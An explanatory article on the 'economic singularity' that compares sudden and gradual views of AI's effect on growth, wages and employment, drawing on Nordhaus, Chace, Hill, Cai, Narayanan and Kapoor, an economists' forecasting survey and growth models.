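# The Economic Singularity: How to Judge Whether AI Will Change Labour and Prices Suddenly or Gradually

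## What an economic singularity means

An economic singularity is a hypothetical, rapid break in how an economy behaves, caused by artificial intelligence (AI). It would be an extreme case of what economists call "regime change", a lasting shift in the relationships that govern growth, wages and prices. People who use the term "economic singularity" disagree about what would break. Some mean that a country's output, which usually rises by a few per cent a year in rich countries, would start to rise many times faster. Others mean that machines would do every paid task better and more cheaply than people, so most people could no longer earn a living from a job. A few mean a slump in which too few people can afford what the economy makes.

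### Where the phrase came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers often credit the idea to von Neumann, but Ulam's sentence is the only source for it, and it contains nothing about wages, output or thinking machines.

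In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

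Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the word "singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and he still expects the event around 2045. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, sets out his economic argument. Incomes grow mainly because workers produce more per hour, and that happens mainly because technology improves. An AI that can do AI research would improve itself, so technology would improve faster and faster, and income growth should speed up too.

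Kurzweil put a number on this in a 2001 essay, writing that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, which policymakers then treated as its limit. FAI found that between 2002 and 2024 growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic. This counts against his forecast, but it is weaker evidence against his argument, because the last step depends on machines doing AI research unaided, which none could do in those years.

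### One name for several events

The term "economic singularity" dates from about 2015, when three writers used it within months of one another, each with a different meaning.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, defines the singularity in terms of growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first circulated in September 2015, revised as Nordhaus 2017 and published in a journal as Nordhaus 2021). He describes it as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which improvements cascade through the economy and growth rises sharply. In the strict form, growth has no upper bound. Nordhaus contrasted this idea with the much older tradition, from Malthus onwards, that expects growth to fade. His tests on American data, which predate the current kind of AI, suggested that no singularity was near.

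The journalist Steven Hill meant nearly the opposite by the term. His book about the gig economy, *Raw Deal*, came out in October 2015, according to Kirkus Reviews. In *Runaway Capitalism Is Crushing American Workers*, an interview with Mark Karlin, Hill described a tipping point at which a few powerful players have captured so much of the wealth that the economy implodes. He said consumer spending made up about 70% of the American economy, and the top 5% of households did around 30% of that spending, up from 23% in 1992. He argued that if firms keep replacing employees with cheap contractors, or automate too many jobs, fewer people can buy what the firms sell. The firms then cut production and lay off more workers, who buy still less. Hill thought the moment was probably "still a ways away".

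This account is flawed, or at least incomplete. The income that workers lose goes to the owners of firms, and if the owners spend it or invest it in new factories and data centres, total demand can hold up. The collapse Hill describes would happen only if owners spent and invested too little, and governments and central banks failed to make up the shortfall.

Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, published *The Economic Singularity* in 2016 and claimed in Forbes (2025) to have coined the term a decade earlier. He uses it for the moment when the vast majority of people have no jobs, because machines can do whatever people do for money "cheaper, better, and faster". He was still using that test in 2026, and he expects the change to come suddenly. People would still cook, raise children and play sport, but nobody would be willing to pay them for it unless a subsidy made up the difference. Chace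 also expects society to be very rich afterwards, and thinks the hard problem will be how to share the wealth.

A fourth use comes from China, where the labour economist Cai Fang published *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (2026), or "Preventing an AI 'Economic Singularity'", in *Beijing Daily* on 2 November. An English rendering in *The Economic Singularity* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) credits Cai with the concept, but Cai credits Hill. Like Hill, he describes a harmful event in which technology passes some threshold of disruption, but he makes AI the main cause. Jobs go first, then wages and consumption weaken, and growth suffers on both the supply side and the demand side. Cai considers the technological singularity inevitable but thinks the right schooling and social protection can prevent the economic one. With active policy, he expects job losses to look like an L followed by a J, which together make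 a U, and he wants governments to keep the time at the bottom short.

Cai places an "employment singularity" between the two, at the point where AI overtakes human skills across the board and ordinary education no longer protects anyone's job. Earlier the same year, *Theorising AI's Impact on China's Employment Future* (Cai, 2026) used "singularity" alone to mean the arrival of AI that matches human intelligence. Cai wrote that automation mostly replaces less skilled people with more skilled ones before that point, whereas afterwards AI tends to replace everybody and differences in skill stop mattering.

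Either event can happen without the other. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour in every job in the country, and one day a machine can do each of those jobs equally well for $19. Employers who care only about cost would replace everyone. This would be Chace's singularity, but on the first day the economy would gain only a dollar for each hour of work. Suppose instead that AI runs the laboratories and most factories, output grows by 20% a year, and people remain indispensable in nursing, building repair and a few dozen other trades. This would be Nordhaus's singularity, and those people might be earning more than ever.

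The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon believed in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, and that productivity would keep rising without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus doubts that these beliefs are compatible. A country cannot quickly double its number of workers, but it can build machines, and if machines do all the work, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can make them. The end of human labour would therefore probably be followed by much faster growth, provided that materials, energy and land did not run short first. This is a prediction about the economy, and it does not follow from the definition of an economic singularity.

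Contracts without benefits and concentrated ownership could produce Hill's event even without AI. It cannot happen at the same time as Nordhaus's, because output cannot soar while firms are closing for lack of customers. Chace expects a few years between the technological singularity and the economic one, but does not claim to know which will come first. Someone who says that "the economic singularity" is near may therefore be predicting a boom, mass unemployment or a depression, and evidence for one of these can be evidence against another.

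### The measures

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods count, so the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted separately from the loaf. Real GDP leaves out the effect of rising prices, and "growth" usually means growth in real GDP. Because growth compounds, its doubling time is more intuitive than its percentage rate.

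| Growth per year | Years until output doubles | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The last row is there because some people forecast it. FAI quotes Elon Musk, who predicts double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and thinks triple-digit growth is possible within about five years.

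A singularity in the mathematical sense requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, so even a steady 100% a year would be ordinary exponential growth. Suppose output takes 35 years to double, then 17.5, then 8.75, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to 70 years, so output would double infinitely many times before year 70. No real economy can do this, because something would run out and the pattern would have to stop before then. But an economy could follow such a path for a while, and "explosive growth" in the strict sense means growth many times the historical rate with the rate still rising.

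GDP also misses some of the value people get from what they buy. Kurzweil relies heavily on this to explain why the boom he expected is absent from the statistics. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and added that much to GDP, while a smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful and adds a few hundred dollars. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the difference between what a thing is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays. Kurzweil may be right that the surplus from digital goods is huge, but, as FAI argues, governments cannot tax a benefit that nobody pays for, so it will not help them with their debts.

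Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery whose staff work a total of 80 hours a day and bake 800 loaves has a productivity of ten loaves an hour. If it buys better ovens and bakes 1,200 loaves in the same 80 hours, its productivity rises by half, to 15 loaves an hour.

Some of that gain came from having more equipment. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. To find it, economists subtract from output growth the growth of each input, weighted by the share of income that goes to it. Suppose workers receive two-thirds of income and owners of capital one-third, and output and capital each grow by 3% while hours worked grow by 1%. Labour accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. The distinction matters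 for AI because a rush to build data centres raises output just by adding capital, whether or not anyone has found a better way to produce things.

The two weights in that sum are the labour share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share, which is the fraction that goes to owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If a firm's income doubles from $3,000 to $6,000 a day while its wage bill goes from $2,000 to $3,000, the labour share drops from two-thirds to a half, but its workers together earn 50% more. Their total pay falls only if the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than income grows.

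The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers or firms switch between two things when their relative price changes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities they use for each 1% change in the ratio of the prices. Nordhaus illustrates it with an economy that makes only information and handicrafts. If the price of information halves relative to handicrafts and the elasticity is 2, people buy four times as much information relative to handicrafts, so their relative spending on it doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on it falls by about 30%. With an elasticity of exactly one, the split of spending stays the same. If information keeps getting relatively cheaper, it therefore comes to dominate spending when the elasticity is above one, while handicrafts do when it is below one. Much of the debate about AI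 and growth is about whether the economy's elasticity is above or below one.

A relative price is the price of one thing measured against another, while the price level is the average of all prices in money. The two can move differently. Say a laptop costs $1,000 and a haircut $20, and some years later they cost $500 and $30. A laptop used to cost 50 haircuts and now costs about 17. But somebody who buys one laptop and 50 haircuts spends $2,000 both times, so for this buyer the price level has not changed. Computing has been an extreme case of a falling relative price. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Overall growth did not take off, because people also need things computation can't replace, such as food, and most production needs labour, energy and materials as well.

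The main rival description of AI is that it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in them, as steam, electricity and computers did. AI could be a very important general-purpose technology, and make everyone a good deal richer over several decades, without causing a singularity in any of the senses above.

### The baseline

For about 150 years, output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year on average, enough to multiply it almost twentyfold. Depressions, wars and recoveries pushed growth far off this rate for years at a time, but it returned. Electric power, cars, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during this period, and none produced a visible lasting jump in the rate. Qiu Xincheng, writing in *China Daily*, cites this record as a reason for caution about AI. Qiu (2026), in *No big bang*, expects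 growth to accelerate gradually, with tasks that improve slowly holding back overall growth.

The figure is for growth per person in a country near the technological frontier. Headlines usually report growth of total GDP, which includes population growth. Poorer countries have grown several times faster for decades by adopting what richer ones had already invented, so rapid growth in a country that is catching up is not a sign of a singularity. A single good quarter also proves little. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 and found that one quarter at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the model's expected range, while one quarter at 5% would not. The exact limits are uncertain because the data cover only five years, starting in a pandemic, but the gap between 5% and 10% is a roughly accurate guide to what should be surprising.

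Growth was far slower than 2% a year before the Industrial Revolution, so the rate is not fixed. It has shifted to a new regime at least once, though the shift took generations.

The labour share, the other half of the baseline, has been fairly stable, with some decline. In the United States it stayed near two-thirds or a little below for most of the twentieth century and has drifted down since about 2000. Hill complained in his interview with Karlin that wages as a share of national income had reached their lowest point since the Second World War.

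Together, the two facts explain why most people have become richer along with the economy. If workers get a constant fraction of output, and output per hour rises by 2% a year, then average hourly pay also rises by 2% a year. If the labour share stopped being constant, pay would no longer rise at the same rate as output per hour, even if growth never changed. For example, if the share fell from 60% to 30% over 20 years while productivity grew at its usual 2% a year, output per hour would rise by almost 50%, but average hourly pay would fall by about 25%.

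## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that "AI will transform the economy overnight" is too vague for any statistic to refute. If growth stays at 2%, its proponent can point to changes in office work, and if little changes within a year, they can say "overnight" meant a decade. To make the claim testable, they have to specify which variable will change, by how much, over what period, and which data will show it.

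A testable claim about growth might be "Real GDP in the United States will rise by at least 10% in some calendar year before 2035, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis." One about jobs might be "The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a paid job will fall from about 80% to below 60% between January 2030 and January 2032, according to the monthly survey of the Bureau of Labor Statistics."

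The choice of variable affects how soon a change would be visible. The labour force participation rate, which many forecasters use, is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Somebody who loses a job on Monday and starts looking on Tuesday still counts as participating, so a wave of layoffs would show up in unemployment long before it showed up in participation. The claim also needs a baseline for the size of the change, since 4% economic growth would be a boom in Germany but a poor year in India.

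Many claims are conditional, such as "once AI can do any office job, most offices will empty within a year". The condition needs its own test, because otherwise the claimant can always reply that the AI wasn't good enough yet.

### Four speeds

Suppose that in January a new model can settle car insurance claims as accurately as experienced staff, and that by the end of the following year a quarter of insurers have bought it. The first fact is about the speed of capability and the second is about the speed of diffusion. Adjustment is a third speed, and it can take years, because each insurer has to connect the system to its records, decide who answers for wrong payments, and retrain or dismiss people, who then have to find other work. The fourth is the speed at which official statistics show the change. American statisticians publish a first estimate of each quarter's GDP about a month after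 the quarter ends and revise it for years. Productivity growth figures fluctuate so much that a lasting rise from 2% to 3% could take several years to stand out.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor insist on separating such stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matched each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for what AI can do, "uplift studies" for how much a product speeds people up, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that follows.

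The stages can look very different at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history. That can be true even though AI assisted with few working hours, because Epoch AI counted users rather than hours.

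### The case for sudden change

Calum Chace uses "economic singularity" to mean the end of paid work for most people, and he accepts that it has not begun. In mid-2026 the largest economies were close to full employment. He attributes this mainly to AI systems' lack of common sense, which makes them unreliable, so people still have to supervise them. He expects researchers to fix this, perhaps before 2030 or perhaps in the following decade, and thinks firms would then replace most of their staff within months.

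For example, a clerk might take an hour, at $30, to process a file. An AI system can do it for $1, but a clerk has to spend half an hour checking the result, so the file costs $16 and the firm still needs half its clerks. Then a better model makes so few mistakes that checking is no longer worth the money. The cost drops to $1 and the firm needs no clerks. The model may have improved only slightly, but it has crossed the threshold at which the remaining jobs disappear. The firm can now charge less than its rivals pay their own clerks, so they have to copy it or go out of business.

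Some economists see no sign of an economic singularity in the data. Chace replies that there were no data on international air travel in 1908 either. He is right that a threshold argument predicts little change before the threshold. But the data would also show little change if the threshold were never going to come, so they aren't evidence for his claim either. To make his claim testable, he needs to give a date for the threshold or a way to recognise it when AI reaches it.

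The bigger problem is explaining why most jobs would disappear at around the same time, even if each one disappears suddenly. Suppose that each of 1,000 equally large occupations collapses within six months of reaching its own threshold, but that the thresholds are spread evenly over 20 years. Then about 5% of the original jobs disappear each year, which would be very painful but gradual. For most jobs to disappear suddenly, the thresholds have to be close together. Chace thinks they will be, because he believes that a single missing ability, common sense, holds AI back everywhere. His case depends mainly on this belief, but he also describes today's systems as geniuses in some respects and fools in others, which is what one would expect if the obstacles differ from task to task.

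Competition is also uneven. An online retailer can lose its customers in a season, but few rivals could put a state school, a court or a public hospital out of business. Many countries require notice and consultation before mass dismissals. A sudden change would also need enough data centres to run millions of AI clerks from the first month.

"We Must Act Now" is the best-known warning that the change could be fast, although its signers claim far less than Chace does. Four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, organised it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates (*We Must Act Now*, 2026). The number was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall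 Ferguson on the right, and according to Fortune (2026) they include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The statement is four sentences long. Its signers write that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They write that many people could lose their jobs and that living standards could rise a great deal. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and to steer AI so that it complements people. The news site The Decoder points out that the language is conditional throughout and that the statement proposes no specific policies.

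The statement gives a date only for AI's capabilities. The signers name no economic variable and no data, so nothing that happens by 2036 could prove them wrong. Some of them go further individually. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic from the University of Virginia, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt and that AI "may give us only a few years". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called a drastic transformation "highly plausible", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

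But the statement is better evidence of how many experts are worried than of what they predict. Someone can sign it without expecting a sudden change, or even a large one. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, signed because he wants companies to build AI that complements people instead of displacing them. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) quotes his published estimate that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution rejected the call to act because it asks policymakers to build guardrails "before they have any idea what they're doing". He may be right about policy, but if he thinks the risk is small, he could still be wrong.

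### The case for gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning that people can remain in control of it and that its economic effects will take decades because firms, laws and habits have to change first. They also count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still used statistical techniques that were decades old. They think the main reason is safety. For example, a system for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the test records it could partly rely on a diagnosis that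 a doctor had already made.

The essay dates from early 2025, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) shift its emphasis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials take years, so they also want to know how regulators could make trials faster. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

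This makes the gradual case much harder to refute with a test score, because Kapoor and colleagues do not deny that new models can pass more exams.

The case for gradual change is weakest where nobody has to reorganise. An old insurer may need ten years to rebuild itself around AI, but a new one can start with 30 employees and use AI for everything else. If customers move to the new firm, the old firm's slowness won't protect its jobs. Trials and licences also slow change in medicine far more than in translation or customer service, where an employer can switch supplier in a week. And AI may do some of the adjusting itself, such as writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or filling in the forms that regulators demand.

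The word "decades" has the same fault as "overnight", since nobody can show it to be wrong for years. A gradualist could predict something that can be checked sooner, such as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Economists in the survey described below forecast a share of 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI progresses rapidly, up from an estimated 3% in 2024. A share of 40% in 2030 would mean that use had spread faster than in either forecast.

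### How far apart the published forecasts are

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to 30% a year. Part of the confusion arises because some are ten-year totals and others are annual rates, and some cover only the gains from AI while others cover total growth.

| Who | Published figure | As an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.71% more productivity over ten years | 0.07 points added |
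| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | about 0.15 points added |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 points a year on labour productivity, in countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 points added |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year on productivity | 1.5 points added |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% growth in a scenario with human-level AI | 18% in total |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% growth or more by the end of the decade | 30% in total |

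AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold, but it divides an annual rate (18%) by a ten-year total (0.71%). When both figures are annual, the ratio is about 250. That ratio still compares total growth with a gain in productivity, and a scenario with an estimate, since Korinek and Suh worked out what would follow if machines became perfect substitutes for workers and did not forecast that they will. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) avoids mixing time periods by converting everything to annual rates, so that a 7% gain over ten years becomes 0.68% a year.

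Some of the remaining gap comes from different inputs to the same calculation. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI can take over by the saving on each task and by labour's share of costs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses this method to estimate a productivity gain of 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. It assumes that 19.9% of tasks are open to AI, that productivity on them rises by 175%, and that labour makes up 57% of costs. The 175% is extrapolated from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, and the calculation assumes that automating all the tasks open to AI is profitable. The result is nearly 30 times Acemoglu's estimate because of different assumptions about both AI and what firms will find profitable.

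### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed survey on these questions, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

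Respondents forecast the American economy, first based on their own expectations and then assuming each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

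| Economists' median forecast | Level in 2025 | 2030, own view | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, own view | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity growth per year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

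Even with rapid AI, the median economist expected growth that the United States has seen before, and unemployment of 6%. The AI professionals forecast higher growth for 2050, at 5.3% in the rapid scenario, but that is still far below 18%. The economists were cautious mainly because of slow and uneven diffusion, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, some also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

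The medians leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario, there was about a one-in-seven chance in the pooled forecast that the participation rate would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

These numbers deserve only limited trust. About 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the final 69 economists came from the group of famous ones. The survey displayed past data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it. Fieldwork ended in February 2026, before that year's later models came out. A separate panel that month gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were barely different.

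### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", argued in 2025 that experts mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from economists expecting different growth under the same scenario, and only 0.3% from economists giving the scenarios different odds. Karger and colleagues concluded, against Cunningham, that economists disagree about how the economy will respond.

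The individual forecasts help explain this result. The middle half of the economists put the probability of the rapid scenario between about 7% and 20%. Since they expect rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes a growth forecast by 0.1 or 0.2 points. But when they all assumed rapid AI, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

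The method overstates how much of the disagreement is about the economy, because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios and so counts a dispute over which of them is more likely as a dispute about the economy. The economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points, so this can explain only part of the disagreement. A second weakness, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two people may both say "rapid" but picture different AI systems.

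The dispute among these economists is mostly about the economy. The survey is less informative about their disagreement with somebody like Chace, because he assumes an AI that can do every task, which is more than the rapid scenario assumes. But in that scenario AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents by 2030, at human cost and reliability, and the economists still expect 6% unemployment. To conclude that most jobs will disappear, they would have to accept Chace's account of competition as well as believe that AI will be extremely capable.

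### Chace's scenario as a set of predictions

Chace presents his scenario as a story set in 2033. Most people earn their living by guiding AI agents, in jobs that changed once in one year, twice in the next and four times in the year after. Then several companies release "human-level agentic labour" within days of each other. Within months, AI has replaced people in most jobs at most companies in the developed world, and the companies that deploy it take a substantial share of world GDP. Some countries ban the systems, but almost all relent within a year. By 2034 the cost of a good standard of living is falling towards zero.

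Chace presents this as one realistic possibility, not a forecast, and gives few numbers. The thresholds below are lenient readings of words such as "majority" and "substantial".

| Statement | Data |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2033, at least three companies sell an AI system that does nine out of ten tasks in a random sample of paid office work, unsupervised, as well as an experienced employee and for less money. | Tests by an independent body |
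| Within 12 months of the third release, fewer than half of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a paid job, down from about 80%. | Monthly survey, Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| By the end of 2034, companies that have replaced most of their staff with such systems produce at least 20% of world GDP. | Company accounts and International Monetary Fund figures |
| Nine in ten of the countries that ban the systems lift the ban within a year. | Published laws |
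| By the end of 2035, a fixed basket of food, housing, heating and clothing takes less than half the share of average income that it took in 2032. | Price surveys and national accounts |

The deadline in the second statement is measured from the release of the systems, so the statement can be tested regardless of whether they arrive in 2029 or 2041. If no company has such a system by the end of 2033, Chace's date is wrong, but his argument about competition is unaffected. If three-quarters of people of prime working age still have jobs a year after the release, that is strong evidence against his argument. A gradualist could make an opposing prediction, for instance that this share will fall by no more than five points in the three years after the release.

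The story can also be checked earlier, because it implies that jobs should be changing faster and faster from about 2030. No official survey that covers most workers tracks how often their duties change, so someone would have to start collecting that data.

### Common errors

The most common error is to switch to a different variable when a prediction fails. Someone predicts mass unemployment, and when unemployment stays at 5% they point to record spending on data centres as proof that the transformation is under way. Kurzweil did something similar when he turned from growth to the benefits that GDP leaves out. Gradualists do this too, as when a person who said that AI would never be able to do legal research later says that research was never the difficult part of a lawyer's job. Making a new claim is fine as long as the old one is recorded as wrong.

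Dates slip in the same way. A claim that something will happen "within five years" is not a prediction if the five years are always counted from the present.

A predicted outcome can also occur partly for reasons other than AI. The surveyed economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly, largely because the population is ageing. With rapid AI progress, they expect 55%. Participation stood at 62% in February 2026, so if it falls to 55%, attributing the whole seven-point decline to AI would overstate its effect by nearly three points.

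## Checking whether machines can replace what is scarce in production

The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected even AI that surpasses people at most tasks to add only about one percentage point to American growth. That forecast depends on whether firms can replace scarce inputs with one that has become extremely cheap. If they can, growth can keep accelerating. If they can't, the scarce inputs will limit growth, however good the machines become.

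### An economy of workers and information capital

Nordhaus models an economy that makes one product from two inputs. He calls the first labour, L, though it stands for everything that isn't information technology, including land and energy. The second is information capital, K, such as computers and software. The quality of this capital, A, improves every year, so output depends on AK, the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. People consume part of the product and invest a fixed fraction of it in more capital.

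Output growth then follows the same kind of sum that economists use to measure total factor productivity:

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

Here α is capital's share of income if markets are competitive. Suppose the quality of machines improves by 10% a year, the amount of capital grows by 3% and the number of workers stays the same. If α is one-third, output grows by 4.3%. If α is nine-tenths, it grows by 11.7%. Growth therefore depends on how α changes as the machines improve, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When effective capital per worker (AK/L) rises tenfold, the ratio of capital income to labour income is multiplied by 10^((σ − 1)/σ). The table starts from a capital share of one-third.

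| Elasticity σ | Exponent (σ − 1)/σ | Capital share after AK/L rises tenfold | Capital share after AK/L rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 44% | 67% |

If the elasticity is below one, extra computing comes to add almost nothing to output because there aren't enough workers to use it. Capital's share falls towards zero, so α drops out of the growth calculation and output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce. Even if computers improve by 10% a year forever, income per person never passes a fixed ceiling.

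With an elasticity of exactly one, α stays constant. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, because people invest a constant fraction of output. Putting the same growth rate on both sides of the sum and solving for it gives

growth of output = growth of L + α/(1 − α) × growth of A

With a capital share of one-third and quality improving by 10% a year, output per worker grows by 5% a year. That would be a boom by American standards, but the growth rate does not rise over time.

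With an elasticity above one, α tends to one and labour drops out. Output becomes simply proportional to AK, so each unit of capital produces more every year, and people invest part of that in more capital, which is itself better than the last lot. The growth rate of output tends to

growth of A + (fraction invested) × (output per unit of capital) − depreciation

The middle term rises by 10% a year along with A, so it doubles about every seven years without limit. Output is still finite on any given date, but growth is explosive in the strict sense.

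Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to check it. He held the workforce constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity to 1.25. Growth passed 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years. It took that long because the exponent is only 0.2. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and raising that share from one-third to 80% requires about a 33,000-fold increase in effective capital per worker. An economy whose growth is certain to run away can therefore still take two generations to reach that point.

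By year 80 of this simulation, wages are rising by 200% a year, although labour's share of income is heading for zero. In a model of this kind, wages grow at 1/σ times the rate of output per worker, or four-fifths of that rate when the elasticity (σ) is 1.25. If output per worker rises a thousandfold, wages rise about 250-fold and labour's share falls to a quarter of what it was. The wage gain shrinks as the elasticity rises. At an elasticity of 2, the same rise in output would raise wages only 32-fold, and if machines were perfect substitutes for people, wages would not rise at all. Nordhaus's singularity therefore benefits workers only if machines are good, but not too good, substitutes for them.

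Nordhaus could not tell from past estimates whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was above or below one. He also considered consumers switching towards cheap digital goods, a shift that can speed up growth but can't make it unbounded.

The elasticity can cross one over time. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision (software that interprets images) and separates the fixed cost of training a system from the small cost of running it. Because of the fixed cost, AI becomes profitable first where a task is done on a large scale. As computing gets cheaper, automation is projected to reach 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, by 2035. Along the way, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one, so labour's share of income first falls and then recovers. A few years of data with an elasticity above one would therefore be weak evidence that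 growth will keep accelerating.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Nordhaus treats labour as a single input. Other economists divide production into tasks, such as answering a customer or fitting a window, and ask which ones machines can do and how much that saves. The effect of small savings is easy to calculate. If a firm saves 10% on a task that makes up 5% of its costs, its total costs fall by 0.5%. Hulten's theorem applies the same calculation to the whole economy, and Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) bases its estimate on that theorem.

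He starts with a figure of 20% for the share of American labour tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages. A study of computer vision found that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks, and he applies that to all of them, which leaves 4.6%. Two experiments put the saving in labour costs at an average of 27%, or 14.4% of total costs once other expenses are included. The product of 4.6% and 14.4% is 0.66%, spread over ten years. (AI Frontiers quotes 0.71%, slightly more than the published paper gives.)

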